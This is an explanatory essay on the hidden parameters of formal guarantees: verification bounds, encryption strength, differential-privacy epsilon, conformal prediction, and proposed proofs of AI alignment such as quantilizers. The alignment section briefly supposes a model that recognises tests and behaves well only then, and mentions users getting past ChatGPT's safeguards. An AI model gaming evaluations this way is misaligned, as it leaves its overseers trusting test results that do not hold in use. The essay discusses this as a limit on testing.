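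The developers can avoid k by supplying a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. The tool checks that an arbitrary round preserves it, which covers any number of rounds. That proof took 0.54 seconds. However, the solver could not prove from the invariant that the result divides both numbers, so the developers settled for proving that the result is greater than zero. A function that always returned 1 would also pass. A buyer would probably choose "unbounded" verification over "bounded", although the bounded proof, had it finished, would have covered the same inputs and guaranteed more.

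Computing time often limits what engineers can prove. Hifitime is a time-keeping library that flew on the Blue Ghost mission to the Moon. Its developers allowed 60 seconds for each proof, and 57 of the 158 automatically generated ones timed out. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers may also restrict the size of the inputs until the unwinding assertion passes. The tool then assumes the limit instead of checking it, so it can't warn anyone that the real program receives larger inputs. The paper adds that an impossible assumption makes every proof succeed, because it leaves no inputs to check.

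### Do small inputs find most bugs?

Engineers who stop at a small bound usually rely on what Daniel Jackson called the small scope hypothesis, the idea that most bugs show up on some small input. The evidence for it is fairly good. Alexandr Andoni and colleagues deliberately put errors into programs that manage data structures, and found that testing the programs on every structure up to a small size exposed almost all of the errors. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems and concluded that three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of them.

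Small inputs that trigger errors can still be hard to find by chance. Amazon's engineers ran 16.8 million random tests on a function that fits data into network packets, and none failed. Kani found an error in 20 seconds. The error occurred near the point where a length no longer fits into one byte, which random inputs rarely hit.

Some errors appear only in inputs larger than the bound, though. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported an error that had gone unnoticed for about nine years in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library. The program adds two positions in a sorted list to find the midpoint, and in a list of about a billion entries the sum can exceed the largest whole number that Java's ordinary integers can hold. A proof for lists of up to a thousand entries would have succeeded despite the error.

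The hypothesis is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to find most bugs quickly than to a buyer who worries about attackers. An attacker needs only one exception, and can read the bound before choosing an input.

### A region instead of a size

For a neural network, the bound is a region X of inputs. Engineers choose X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a solver tries to prove that the network's output f(x) is in Y for every x in X. If X contains everything within a certain distance of one input and the proof succeeds, that distance is called a certified radius.

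In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved a bound for most of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The networks score each possible instruction, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The proof shows that when another aircraft is distant and much slower than the drone, the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500. "Distant" means at least 55,947.691 feet away, and "much slower" means that the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 60 or less.

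On the networks' internal scale, these limits are simply 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45, although they look like the outcome of a careful aviation study. The networks accept distances of up to 60,760 feet, so the region covers the top 8% of the distances and 5% of each range of speeds, or about one five-thousandth of all possible inputs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the drone gets the "clear of conflict" instruction, because another instruction may have an even lower score. Katz and colleagues proved other properties over other regions, but whoever relies on the system still has to work out which situations fall between them, and giving distances in a familiar unit like feet doesn't make that easier.

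### Counting what is verified

Claims about large projects usually give the number of things verified, which can be as misleading as omitting the bound. Since November 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation have run a contest to prove that Rust's standard library is free of undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour is any operation, such as reading outside an array, after which the language no longer defines what the program will do. Cook and colleagues' tool generated proof attempts for 16,748 of the library's roughly 34,000 functions, and 11,970 succeeded.

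*Kani* gives the figure as over 16,000 "verified per code change", which must count attempts, since 4,778 of them fail. Tautschnig (2026), who worked on both papers, advertised a conference talk with the more careful "over 11,000 functions now machine-proved free of key memory-safety violations". Even these successful proofs can mean different things. In the table, "unsafe" functions may do things the Rust compiler can't check, and a contract states what must be true when a function is called and what will be true when it returns.

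| Kind of function | Proved | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10,194 | No error of the kinds Kani can detect, including in any unsafe code the function calls |
| Safe wrapper around unsafe code | 970 | The same, for the unsafe code inside it |
| Unsafe, with a contract | 184 | No such error if the caller meets the contract |
| Unsafe, without a contract | 622 | Either the function is harmless or Kani can't detect its particular danger |

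Kani reports a failure when a loop exceeds the bound, so the bound is not the main weakness of these proofs. But the tool skipped 17,207 functions, including many that take references to other data or work with any type of data. Many of the skipped functions probably loop over data of arbitrary length, where a bound would matter most. Other tools, such as VeriFast, can avoid the bound but require much more work. A VeriFast proof of the library's linked list holds for lists of any length and directly covers 19 functions.

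The campaign has found no new memory-safety vulnerability in the library, so its main product is assurance, which depends on users knowing what it covers. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* explains this fairly well. It lists the kinds of error the tool checks for and states that the 11,970 results do not all provide the same level of assurance.

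### What users of the 123 libraries are told

Anthropic's project proved no-crash theorems for inputs below 64 megabytes and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It covered 239 entry points for random testing (fuzzing), about two per library. A small trusted program inside the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

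A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. Rocq has checked the proofs, so nobody needs to read them, but people do need to read the theorem statements and know which program they are about.

The 64-megabyte limit is probably the easiest part for a user to deal with, since a web service can reject larger files with a line or two of code. The differences between the program that Claude proved safe and the one a user has installed are harder to account for. The theorems cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that most servers and laptops don't use. Each program runs as a single thread and includes all its libraries in one file. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading libraries when the program starts) and malfunctioning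 hardware as risks the proofs don't cover.

Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof about repaired code doesn't protect someone running the old version. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, so users of a library that needed a fix may be unable to check the proof. They also have to find out for themselves whether their copy includes the fix.

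Some of the project's other theorems establish more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To test the description, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, leaving about 850 disagreements, all in known edge cases. No proof could have revealed these, because they are differences between the description and the real Python.

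How much of this a user learns depends on where they look. Anthropic's two-sentence summary of the project mentions "security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries" but no size limit. The full article has a chapter on limitations. EconoTimes gives the limit directly under its headline and warns that the libraries may have other bugs. Someone who installs a library with a package manager normally sees only a name and a version number.

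Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved and what they had to trust. For one of these libraries, the label might read "no crashes in two named fuzz tests, one thread, RISC-V, inputs under 64 MB", which would fit on a package page. Unlike "formally verified", that label might lead users to limit file sizes and keep testing programs that use several threads.

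### The VIPER dispute

A dispute over a computer chip shows what can happen when a seller leaves out such details. In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a fault could kill people. A small company, Charter Technologies, obtained a licence to sell it commercially and advertised it as having a proof that it met its specification. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first commercially available microprocessor whose design was claimed to have such a proof.

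The designers had described the chip at four levels of detail, from what each instruction should do at the top to the logic gates at the bottom. A full proof had to connect each level with the next. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to prove the first connection but only part of the second, which led to a model of the chip's main blocks. The laboratory's engineers checked the lowest connection by other means, including simulation. So this proof also stopped at a bound, in this case a certain depth in the design, and readers could not tell that depth from the word "proof" in an advertisement.

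In her 1988 report, Cohn had warned against careless use of the word "verified". Her 1989 paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explained that a proof can only relate one model of a chip to another. It cannot show that the bottom model matches the silicon, or that the top one matches what the designers wanted. In 1990, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt reviewed the VIPER work for NASA and concluded that the chip had been verified only in the engineers' traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking.

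Others thought this standard was too strict. In his later history, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), MacKenzie quotes Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company known for formal methods. Thomas argued that most of mathematics would be unproved if only a fully formal derivation counted. That is a reasonable defence of the word "proof", but a buyer still needs to know which checks the makers carried out. Charter sued the Ministry in 1991, claiming it had lost money because the Ministry had misrepresented the proof. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what "proof" meant.

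The dispute reached the courts without anyone having to show that a chip had malfunctioned. Cohn's reports had openly stated the limits of the proof, but they had evidently not settled what Charter, a licensee, expected of it. In response to the ambiguity, the Ministry's interim standard for safety-critical software, issued in April 1991, distinguished "formal proof" from "rigorous argument" so that a contract could specify one or the other.

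### Bugs at the edge of the proof

A system can still have bugs even if its proof has no bound. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs from a study of three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that groups of servers keep their data consistent.

Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs. The other two were in the specifications. After more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues had found no bugs in the verified protocols. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so proof had apparently worked very well where the developers had applied it.

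One of the shim bugs resembles the fault Lim and colleagues found in a library whose stream a client may read twice. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed if only part of the request had arrived. Three other bugs in Verdi involved limited resources and could crash a server when another server fell behind. A theorem may cover any number of messages, but a real machine has finite memory, so a system with an "unbounded" proof can still have a bound that nobody has written down.

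These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to show where faults usually lie in verified systems, but they do suggest where to test. The vulnerable interface code was only a few hundred lines in a typical system, and a testing kit aimed at it and the other trusted parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A deployer who stops testing because a system is "verified" would lose the checks that found these bugs.

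### What the surveys asked

Surveys of people who use formal methods, as these techniques are called, have mostly covered adoption. In a study published in 2020, Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler questioned 216 professionals from Europe and North America. Respondents generally found the methods useful but hard to use, and intended to use them more. Hubert Garavel and colleagues surveyed 130 experts the same year, and most named engineers' lack of training as an obstacle. Neither survey tested whether people who rely on a verified program can say where its proof stops.

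For some uses, training matters less than the experts' answer suggests. Hifitime's author had little experience of verification when he wrote the library's first 11 proof attempts. They checked only for crashes, yet revealed eight kinds of bug that 78 existing tests had missed. Anyone can run the example that comes with a failed proof, but a reader needs to know about bounds and assumptions to interpret a successful one.

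In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) noted considerable disagreement about whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects, and examined systems in actual use rather than opinions. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 such systems in which even the largest efforts needed dedicated experts and several person-years of work. Buyers of those systems could ask the experts what the proof covered. Keles thinks people also trusted such claims because a researcher who proved something trivial would have lost their reputation, and estimates that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. Most of that software will reach users who have no expert to ask.

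## Can a guarantee work if its users cannot read its parameters?

Most people who rely on encryption have no expert to ask either. Few of those who look for the padlock in a web browser could explain 128-bit security, yet many would not enter a card number if the padlock were missing. Encryption is the best counterexample to the idea that a guarantee can change what people do only if they understand its parameters. It works because other people handle the parameter for users, and it is less clear that anyone can do the same for epsilon, certified radii and verification bounds.

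### What 128 bits means

An encryption method has s bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^s operations. AES, the standard method for encrypting files and web traffic, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and no known attack on it is much faster than trying every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need 11 trillion years to try them all, and adding one bit to the key would double the time.

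Websites use RSA and elliptic-curve methods to prove their identity and agree on keys. These methods need longer keys because attackers have shortcuts. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a NIST draft, lists the key sizes that give equal strength. The last column of the table shows how long the same billion computers would take to perform 2^s operations.

| Security strength | AES key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Time to break |
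|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | – | 1,024 bits | 160 bits | 2 weeks |
| 112 bits | – | 2,048 bits | 224 bits | 165 million years |
| 128 bits | 128 bits | 3,072 bits | 256 bits | 11 trillion years |
| 256 bits | 256 bits | 15,360 bits | 512 bits | about 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

A 2,048-bit RSA key is weaker than a 128-bit AES key, so someone who compared only their lengths would misjudge which is stronger. These strengths are also estimates based on known attacks, and a better attack would lower them, whereas a correctly calculated epsilon is a proven bound that holds against every attack.

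NIST turns the estimates into instructions. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), also a draft, labels each algorithm and key length with a term such as "acceptable", "deprecated" or "disallowed". US federal agencies currently need at least 112 bits of security to encrypt or sign data. The draft keeps a plan to require 128 bits from 2031 for ciphers like AES and for hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data. An engineer can follow these labels without knowing what a bit of security is. Only "deprecated" requires a judgement, because it means there is some risk and the data's owner must decide whether to accept it.

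Barker and Barker write that better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have brought the single number of bits into question, and their draft adds five categories that compare an algorithm with a familiar one, such as AES-128. A 3,072-bit RSA key has 128 bits of security against ordinary computers but doesn't reach even the lowest category, because a quantum computer could break it fairly easily. The single number left out this important difference, much as epsilon leaves out the type of noise. But most people won't have to learn the categories, because browser makers and other software companies can make the change for them.

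### When developers choose for themselves

Programmers who build encryption into their own products have to make more of these choices. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) looked for six kinds of mistake in 11,748 apps that used cryptography. They found at least one mistake in 10,327 of the apps, or 88%.

None of the six kinds concerned key length. In 3,644 apps, the programmer had written the key into the app itself, where anyone who takes the app apart can read it. An attacker then needs only one try, however long the key is. The researchers extracted such a key from a game with at least 50 million installations and could easily decrypt the data it exchanged with its servers.

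The most common mistake was using ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of text identically, so an observer can see where a message repeats. Of the 7,656 apps with this fault, 5,656 had it because their programmers asked for AES or another cipher without naming a mode, and the software library defaulted to ECB. The same library has a good default for CBC, a safer mode that needs a random starting value. It generates the value if the programmer doesn't supply one, but in 1,932 apps the programmer supplied a constant.

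The 88% figure is the share of these apps that contain misuse, not the share that an attacker could break. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) points out that the studies finding misuse in 87% to 96% of such apps had not examined how valid or serious the findings were.

Programmers in a more recent study did not do much better. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two security tasks and told them that the researchers would evaluate the security of their code. None of the programs was fully secure. One task was to connect safely to a server. Java checks by default that the server's certificate is genuine, and 41 of the 44 developers left that check in place. For this kind of connection, Java doesn't automatically check that the certificate belongs to the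 intended server, and none of the developers added that check. Only four said their connection code was insecure.

Each developer did one of the tasks with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant then running GPT-4o, a model far behind today's. Using Copilot made no significant difference to security. When the researchers later asked it to review the code for security, it corrected 13 of 14 cases in which developers had chosen an outdated version of the connection protocol or none at all. Newer models may need less prompting, but *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that language models still repeated human programmers' mistakes and also made up functions that don't exist.

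### The price of extra strength

Encryption seems to protect people who can't interpret its parameters when extra strength takes little extra computation, an expert body sets the threshold, the software's defaults are safe and somebody notices failures. The programmers in these studies could add strength with little extra computation and had published thresholds, but their software's defaults were unreliable and they rarely noticed their own mistakes.

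It probably matters most that stronger encryption takes little extra computing time. According to Barker and Barker, AES is only a little slower with longer keys, and going from 128 to 256 bits squares the number of keys an attacker has to try. Barker and Roginsky write that the right strength depends on how sensitive the data are, and that the owner has to determine it. Experts say the same about epsilon. With encryption, though, the owner can avoid the question by giving all data the strength that the most sensitive data need.

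Developers can't choose one strict epsilon for everyone. Halving epsilon doubles the Laplace noise, so a value strict enough for medical records would ruin many statistics that carry little risk. Larger certified radii also reduce a model's accuracy. Verification bounds are more like cryptographic key lengths. A proof for inputs up to 64 megabytes takes more work than a proof for one megabyte, but it doesn't make the program slower or its results worse, so developers can choose a generous bound for everyone if their tools can finish the proof.

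### Who could set the threshold?

The nearest thing to a standard for differential privacy is NIST's Special Publication 800-226, guidelines by Near and Darais written in response to an executive order of October 2023. The guidelines arrange the factors an evaluator should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid", and epsilon is only one of them. They also describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system. When NIST announced the guidelines, it acknowledged that a lack of standards can make differential privacy harder to use and adopt.

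But these privacy guidelines set no maximum epsilon and have no equivalent of "acceptable" or "disallowed". A buyer can learn from them what to ask a vendor, but still has to judge the answers. Unlike the key-size guidance, they don't reduce how much an engineer needs to understand, and may even increase it.

NIST could hardly have set a single limit, because it would mean something different for each unit of privacy, and experts disagree about the limit even for the same kind of data. A limit might work for a narrow class of releases, such as one-off tables of counts with the person as the unit of privacy and a fixed delta. NIST is unlikely to set one now, because the department it belongs to banned noise from its own statistics in June 2026.

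Setting a standard radius would be even harder, because someone would first have to decide which attacks it should cover. A radius large enough for a sticker on a road sign might include images that should get a different label. Verification bounds often don't need an outside authority, because the operator of a service can refuse any input larger than the proof allows.

### Defaults that wear out

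Desfontaines, who helped introduce differential privacy at a large technology company, argues in his PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, that searching for a perfect epsilon is a poor use of resources. He would start every project with a reasonable default. If the default makes the results useless, he thinks raising epsilon is often the wrong remedy. The team may be publishing figures for every minute when hourly ones would do, or the data may be too detailed for any form of anonymisation. He would reserve detailed discussion for projects where a small change in epsilon decides whether the results are usable. He also suggests software could choose delta automatically.

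A default epsilon would spare most engineers a decision they are poorly equipped to make, and it might well produce stricter values than precedent does. However, the default applies to only one run of the software. An analyst who accepts a default of 1 and publishes new results from the same people's data every week reaches a total epsilon of 52 in a year by simple addition. Encryption doesn't have this problem because, in the thesis's words, "the union of encrypted data is still encrypted".

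Combining encryption methods can still weaken security. Barker and Barker give the example of a 256-bit key encrypted with a 128-bit key, which leaves only 128 bits of security. But this loss doesn't grow with use, and an engineer can find it by looking for the weakest part.

Software could track the privacy budget and refuse to run once it is used up. Desfontaines warns that strict limits hinder honest analysts, who usually need many attempts before they know what to publish, and concludes that analysts must understand the budget. So even if a good default spares them from choosing epsilon, they still need to know that it accumulates.

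Certified radii and verification bounds don't weaken with repeated use like this, because certifying one image does not affect the certificate for another. Program-checking tools can also enable unwinding assertions by default, which is especially safe because the proof then fails if the developer sets the loop limit too low.

### When the code does not match the proof

Failures of encryption are often silent too. *From base cases to backdoors* (2025) reports that popular tools for finding programmers' mistakes are highly ineffective, even at finding the kinds they claim to detect. But thousands of products share a few algorithms, so when researchers find a weakness in an algorithm, NIST can change its label for everybody. Systems with differential privacy vary much more, and an error in one may affect only that system.

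One common error involves DP-SGD, the method engineers mostly use to train machine learning models with differential privacy. DP-SGD trains the model in many steps, each using a small batch of records and adding noise to what the model learns from them. The usual proof assumes that every record has the same small chance of entering each batch, independently of the other records. This random sampling allows a much lower epsilon for the same amount of noise.

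Most programs instead shuffle the records and split them into batches of equal size, so that each record appears exactly once in every pass through the data. Shuffling is faster with large datasets and suits the hardware better, but nobody knows how to calculate a tight epsilon for it. Engineers commonly shuffle the data and then report the epsilon for independent sampling, according to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024). The software library Opacus is an exception that offers the sampling the proof assumes, but that sampling works well only if the computer can quickly fetch records from anywhere in the dataset.

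*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simplified version of DP-SGD training and found that shuffling can give substantially less privacy than the reported values imply. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) then measured the leakage from models trained with shuffling, including some with the settings of leading published models, and found that it was up to four times the claimed epsilon.

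For a small network that classifies pictures of clothes, with batches of 100 and a claimed epsilon of 1, the measured epsilon was 3.46. Ignoring delta, an attacker's suspicion could then grow from 10% to 78%, whereas the claimed value limits it to 23%. With batches of 1,000, the measured epsilon was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. Some programmers simplify the shuffling further by forming the batches first and then shuffling them. With this method and a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the measured epsilon was 1.00.

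Someone who understood epsilon perfectly would have been misled as badly as someone who had never heard of it, because the number was wrong. The same was true of the figure for OhmConnect's customers, which also depended on a mistake about sampling. Teaching users to interpret epsilon can't protect them from such errors, so even those who understand it need experts to check the code.

### What a privacy audit can show

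Annamalai and colleagues measured the leakage by auditing, which means attacking a system under controlled conditions. The auditor chooses a record, and a coin toss decides whether the model's training data will include it. After training, the auditor examines the result and guesses whether the record was included. The auditor repeats this many times and counts the false positives and false negatives.

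Differential privacy limits these error rates, so they give a minimum for epsilon. If α and β are cautious upper estimates of the false positive and false negative rates, then

ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α)

and the same holds with α and β exchanged. Suppose that the auditor is confident that α is at most 5% and β at most 40%. With a negligible δ, epsilon must be at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. If the vendor claimed 1, the claim is almost certainly false.

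A reassuring result, such as the 0.96 in the test with larger batches, is much less informative, since a better attack might give a higher figure. The number of trials also limits what this kind of audit can find. Even if the auditor guesses correctly in all 1,000 trials with the record and all 1,000 without it, the true error rates could still be around 0.3%, and the formula then gives an epsilon below 6. A model that stored every record in plain text would pass this audit if its maker claimed an epsilon of 8. To refute that claim, the auditor would need roughly 10,000 trials of each kind, and each trial requires training a model. Some methods need only one training run, but Annamalai and colleagues did not find them precise enough for DP-SGD.

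Auditors also need far more access than most buyers have. Many of the discrepancies appeared only when batches were small and the auditor could insert specially made data into training. Annamalai and colleagues still count these discrepancies as violations, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every setting and against the strongest attacker.

A false claim about a radius is easier to catch than a false claim about privacy, because people whose data leak may never find out. One altered image inside the radius that changes the classifier's answer disproves the claim, as in the rounding attacks by Jin and colleagues. A proof checker can recheck a verified program, and users will usually notice if the program crashes on an input larger than the proof covers.

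### Choosing from a set of answers

Conformal prediction is a guarantee that users can to some extent check for themselves. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To build the sets, a developer might run the model on 99 examples with known answers. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. The developer then takes the 90th lowest score as a threshold. If it is 0.8, the set for a new case includes every answer to which the model gives a probability above 20%. As long as new cases come from the same source as the examples, the set C(x) for a case x contains the right answer y with

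Pr[y ∈ C(x)] ≥ 0.9

Users don't need to know any of this. They see a short set when the model is confident and a long one when it isn't.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such sets help. The researchers asked 450 people to name objects in photographs, recognise emotions in online comments or say what kind of thing a name referred to. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets. The sets contained the right answer equally often for both groups with help, and the researchers told both groups how often that was. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the three most likely answers. In the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%.

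They also seemed to trust the sets about as much as they should.

| Task | Stated rate of sets with the right answer | Answers taken from conformal sets | Answers taken from three fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Emotions | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The sets improved participants' decisions, but this doesn't show that people can use a statistical guarantee correctly without knowing the theory. The researchers didn't vary the stated rate while keeping the sets the same, so we can't tell from the results whether anybody used the number. Participants also practised on 20 examples and saw the right answer after every response, so they could have learned from experience how far to trust the sets. That feedback may have been as useful as the guarantee. Someone who wants to know what an attacker has learned from a noisy table gets no such feedback.

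The sets also helped only up to a point. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. When the model was bad at recognising a type of object, such as batteries or buckets, people given its sets tended to do worse than people without help.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports another large experiment, in which conformal sets were no better than simpler displays for easy images and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat more than simpler displays with images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. The theorem doesn't generally cover such images, so the benefit may have come from seeing a few plausible answers rather than from the promised rate.

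In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that the coverage rate matches what decision makers want to know. The rate is an average over all cases, but a doctor may care most about not missing a particular disease. If one patient in a hundred has a rare cancer, prediction sets that never include that cancer can still contain the right diagnosis for 90% of all patients.

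## What parameters would a proof of alignment carry?

Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system won't cause serious harm even if it is more capable than the people who check its work. This is part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Nobody has such a proof for a powerful general-purpose system, but several proposals are specific enough to show which numbers one would contain. A company or government would have to judge those numbers before relying on the proof.

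### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

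One of their examples is a self-driving car. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model covers the car's parts, other road users and the weather. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

A simple guarantee of this kind could take the form

Pr[harm within time T, according to m] ≤ p for every world model m in M

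The parameters are the probability p, the time horizon T and the set of models M. The guarantee is stronger if p is smaller, T is longer or M is larger. A larger M strengthens it because the limit has to hold in more of the ways the world might be.

M is the hardest of the three to judge because it isn't a number. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. A simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. At level 5 there is no model, because the proof covers every possible world. A buyer could easily learn a model's level, but a model can pass an audit and still omit an important effect.

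The time horizon matters even when p is zero. Suppose the world model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system is perfectly safe in the model for n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. That lower bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps, 37% for a million and less than 0.01% for ten million. For a system that takes a million steps a day, a valid proof of perfect safety would therefore guarantee only a 37% chance of staying safe through the first day.

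The proof may also limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, an option Ammann mentions in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme. An electricity company might learn that a controller adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a blackout, but it would still have to find out how high the risk was without the controller. Epsilon in differential privacy is relative in a similar way, since it limits only what others learn because someone's data were included.

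### One in a million, a billion times

Suppose a vendor proves that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁶ per interaction. This sounds strict, but over a billion interactions it allows

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 expected harms

The calculation doesn't require the interactions to be independent. Whether 1,000 is acceptable depends on what the specification counts as harm, which could be anything from a misleading answer to a death.

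The same expected number of harms can also describe very different dangers. If failures are independent, a billion interactions will produce at most about 1,000 harms, spread across many users. If instead there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single hidden fault makes every interaction harmful, there will almost certainly be no harms, but there could be a billion at once. The vendor's limit holds in both cases. To keep the chance of even one harm in a billion interactions below 1% by adding up the limits for each interaction, the vendor would have to prove a limit of 10⁻¹¹ per interaction.

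Dalrymple and colleagues mention a better format, the societal risk curve, which gives the permitted number of events per year for each size of event. A minister or an insurer could use such a curve without knowing how often people use the system. The vendor would have to track usage and recalculate p whenever usage grew.

### Certificates from random prompts

Testers can already obtain a weaker, statistical guarantee for a language model. They choose a distribution of prompts, draw n prompts from it at random and check each response for harm. A model that responds harmfully at a rate p gets through all n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can be 95% confident that

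p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Three thousand harmless responses support a limit of 0.1%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker evidence for cars. They conclude that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing that test, so their conclusion has only 63% confidence.

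The prompt distribution is the most important parameter, and people are likely to overlook it. The limit applies to prompts drawn at random from this distribution, but real users choose their prompts. If one prompt in a billion defeats the model's safeguards, testers will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times a day. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A vendor could also get a better figure by choosing a distribution of easier prompts.

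A capable model might recognise a test and behave well only then. The testers' calculation would be correct, but the model would have noticed a difference between the test prompts and those in use that the testers had missed. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems.

### Quantilizers and their baseline

An agent that always picks the action with the highest score can do great damage if the score omits something people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a less extreme design called a quantilizer.

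A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the range of actions a human trader might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline, so for any set S of actions,

Pr[quantilizer's action ∈ S] ≤ (1/q) · Pr[baseline action ∈ S]

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, for any cost that is never negative. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times. If the baseline is a trader whose actions each do an average of £50 of damage that the score doesn't count, the quantilizer's actions can each do up to £5,000 on average.

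A manager can easily multiply the baseline rate of catastrophic actions by 100, but finding that rate is much harder. If one in 10,000 of a trader's possible actions would crash the market, then in the worst case those actions are also among the most profitable, and the quantilizer takes one of them with a probability of 1%. If the rate is one in 100, those actions could make up the entire top 1%, and the theorem gives no protection. To be 95% confident that the baseline rate is no higher than one in 10,000, someone would have to observe about 30,000 of the trader's actions without a crash.

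The limit that q sets has the same form as differential privacy with δ at zero, but applies in only one direction. A q of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of about 4.6, and the risk grows with repeated use in a similar way. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a baseline probability of one in 1,000, its baseline probability is one in a billion. If the agent quantilizes each action separately, each can become 100 times as likely, and the disaster a million times as likely. If it quantilizes complete three-step plans, the disaster can become only 100 times as likely, but someone has to supply a safe baseline of complete plans.

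The condition that costs are never negative is also easy to miss. If some actions in the baseline prevent disasters as large as the ones others cause, their negative costs could bring the average close to zero. Multiplying that average by 100 would suggest that the quantilizer was harmless, when it might favour the actions that cause disasters.

### The most cautious plausible theory

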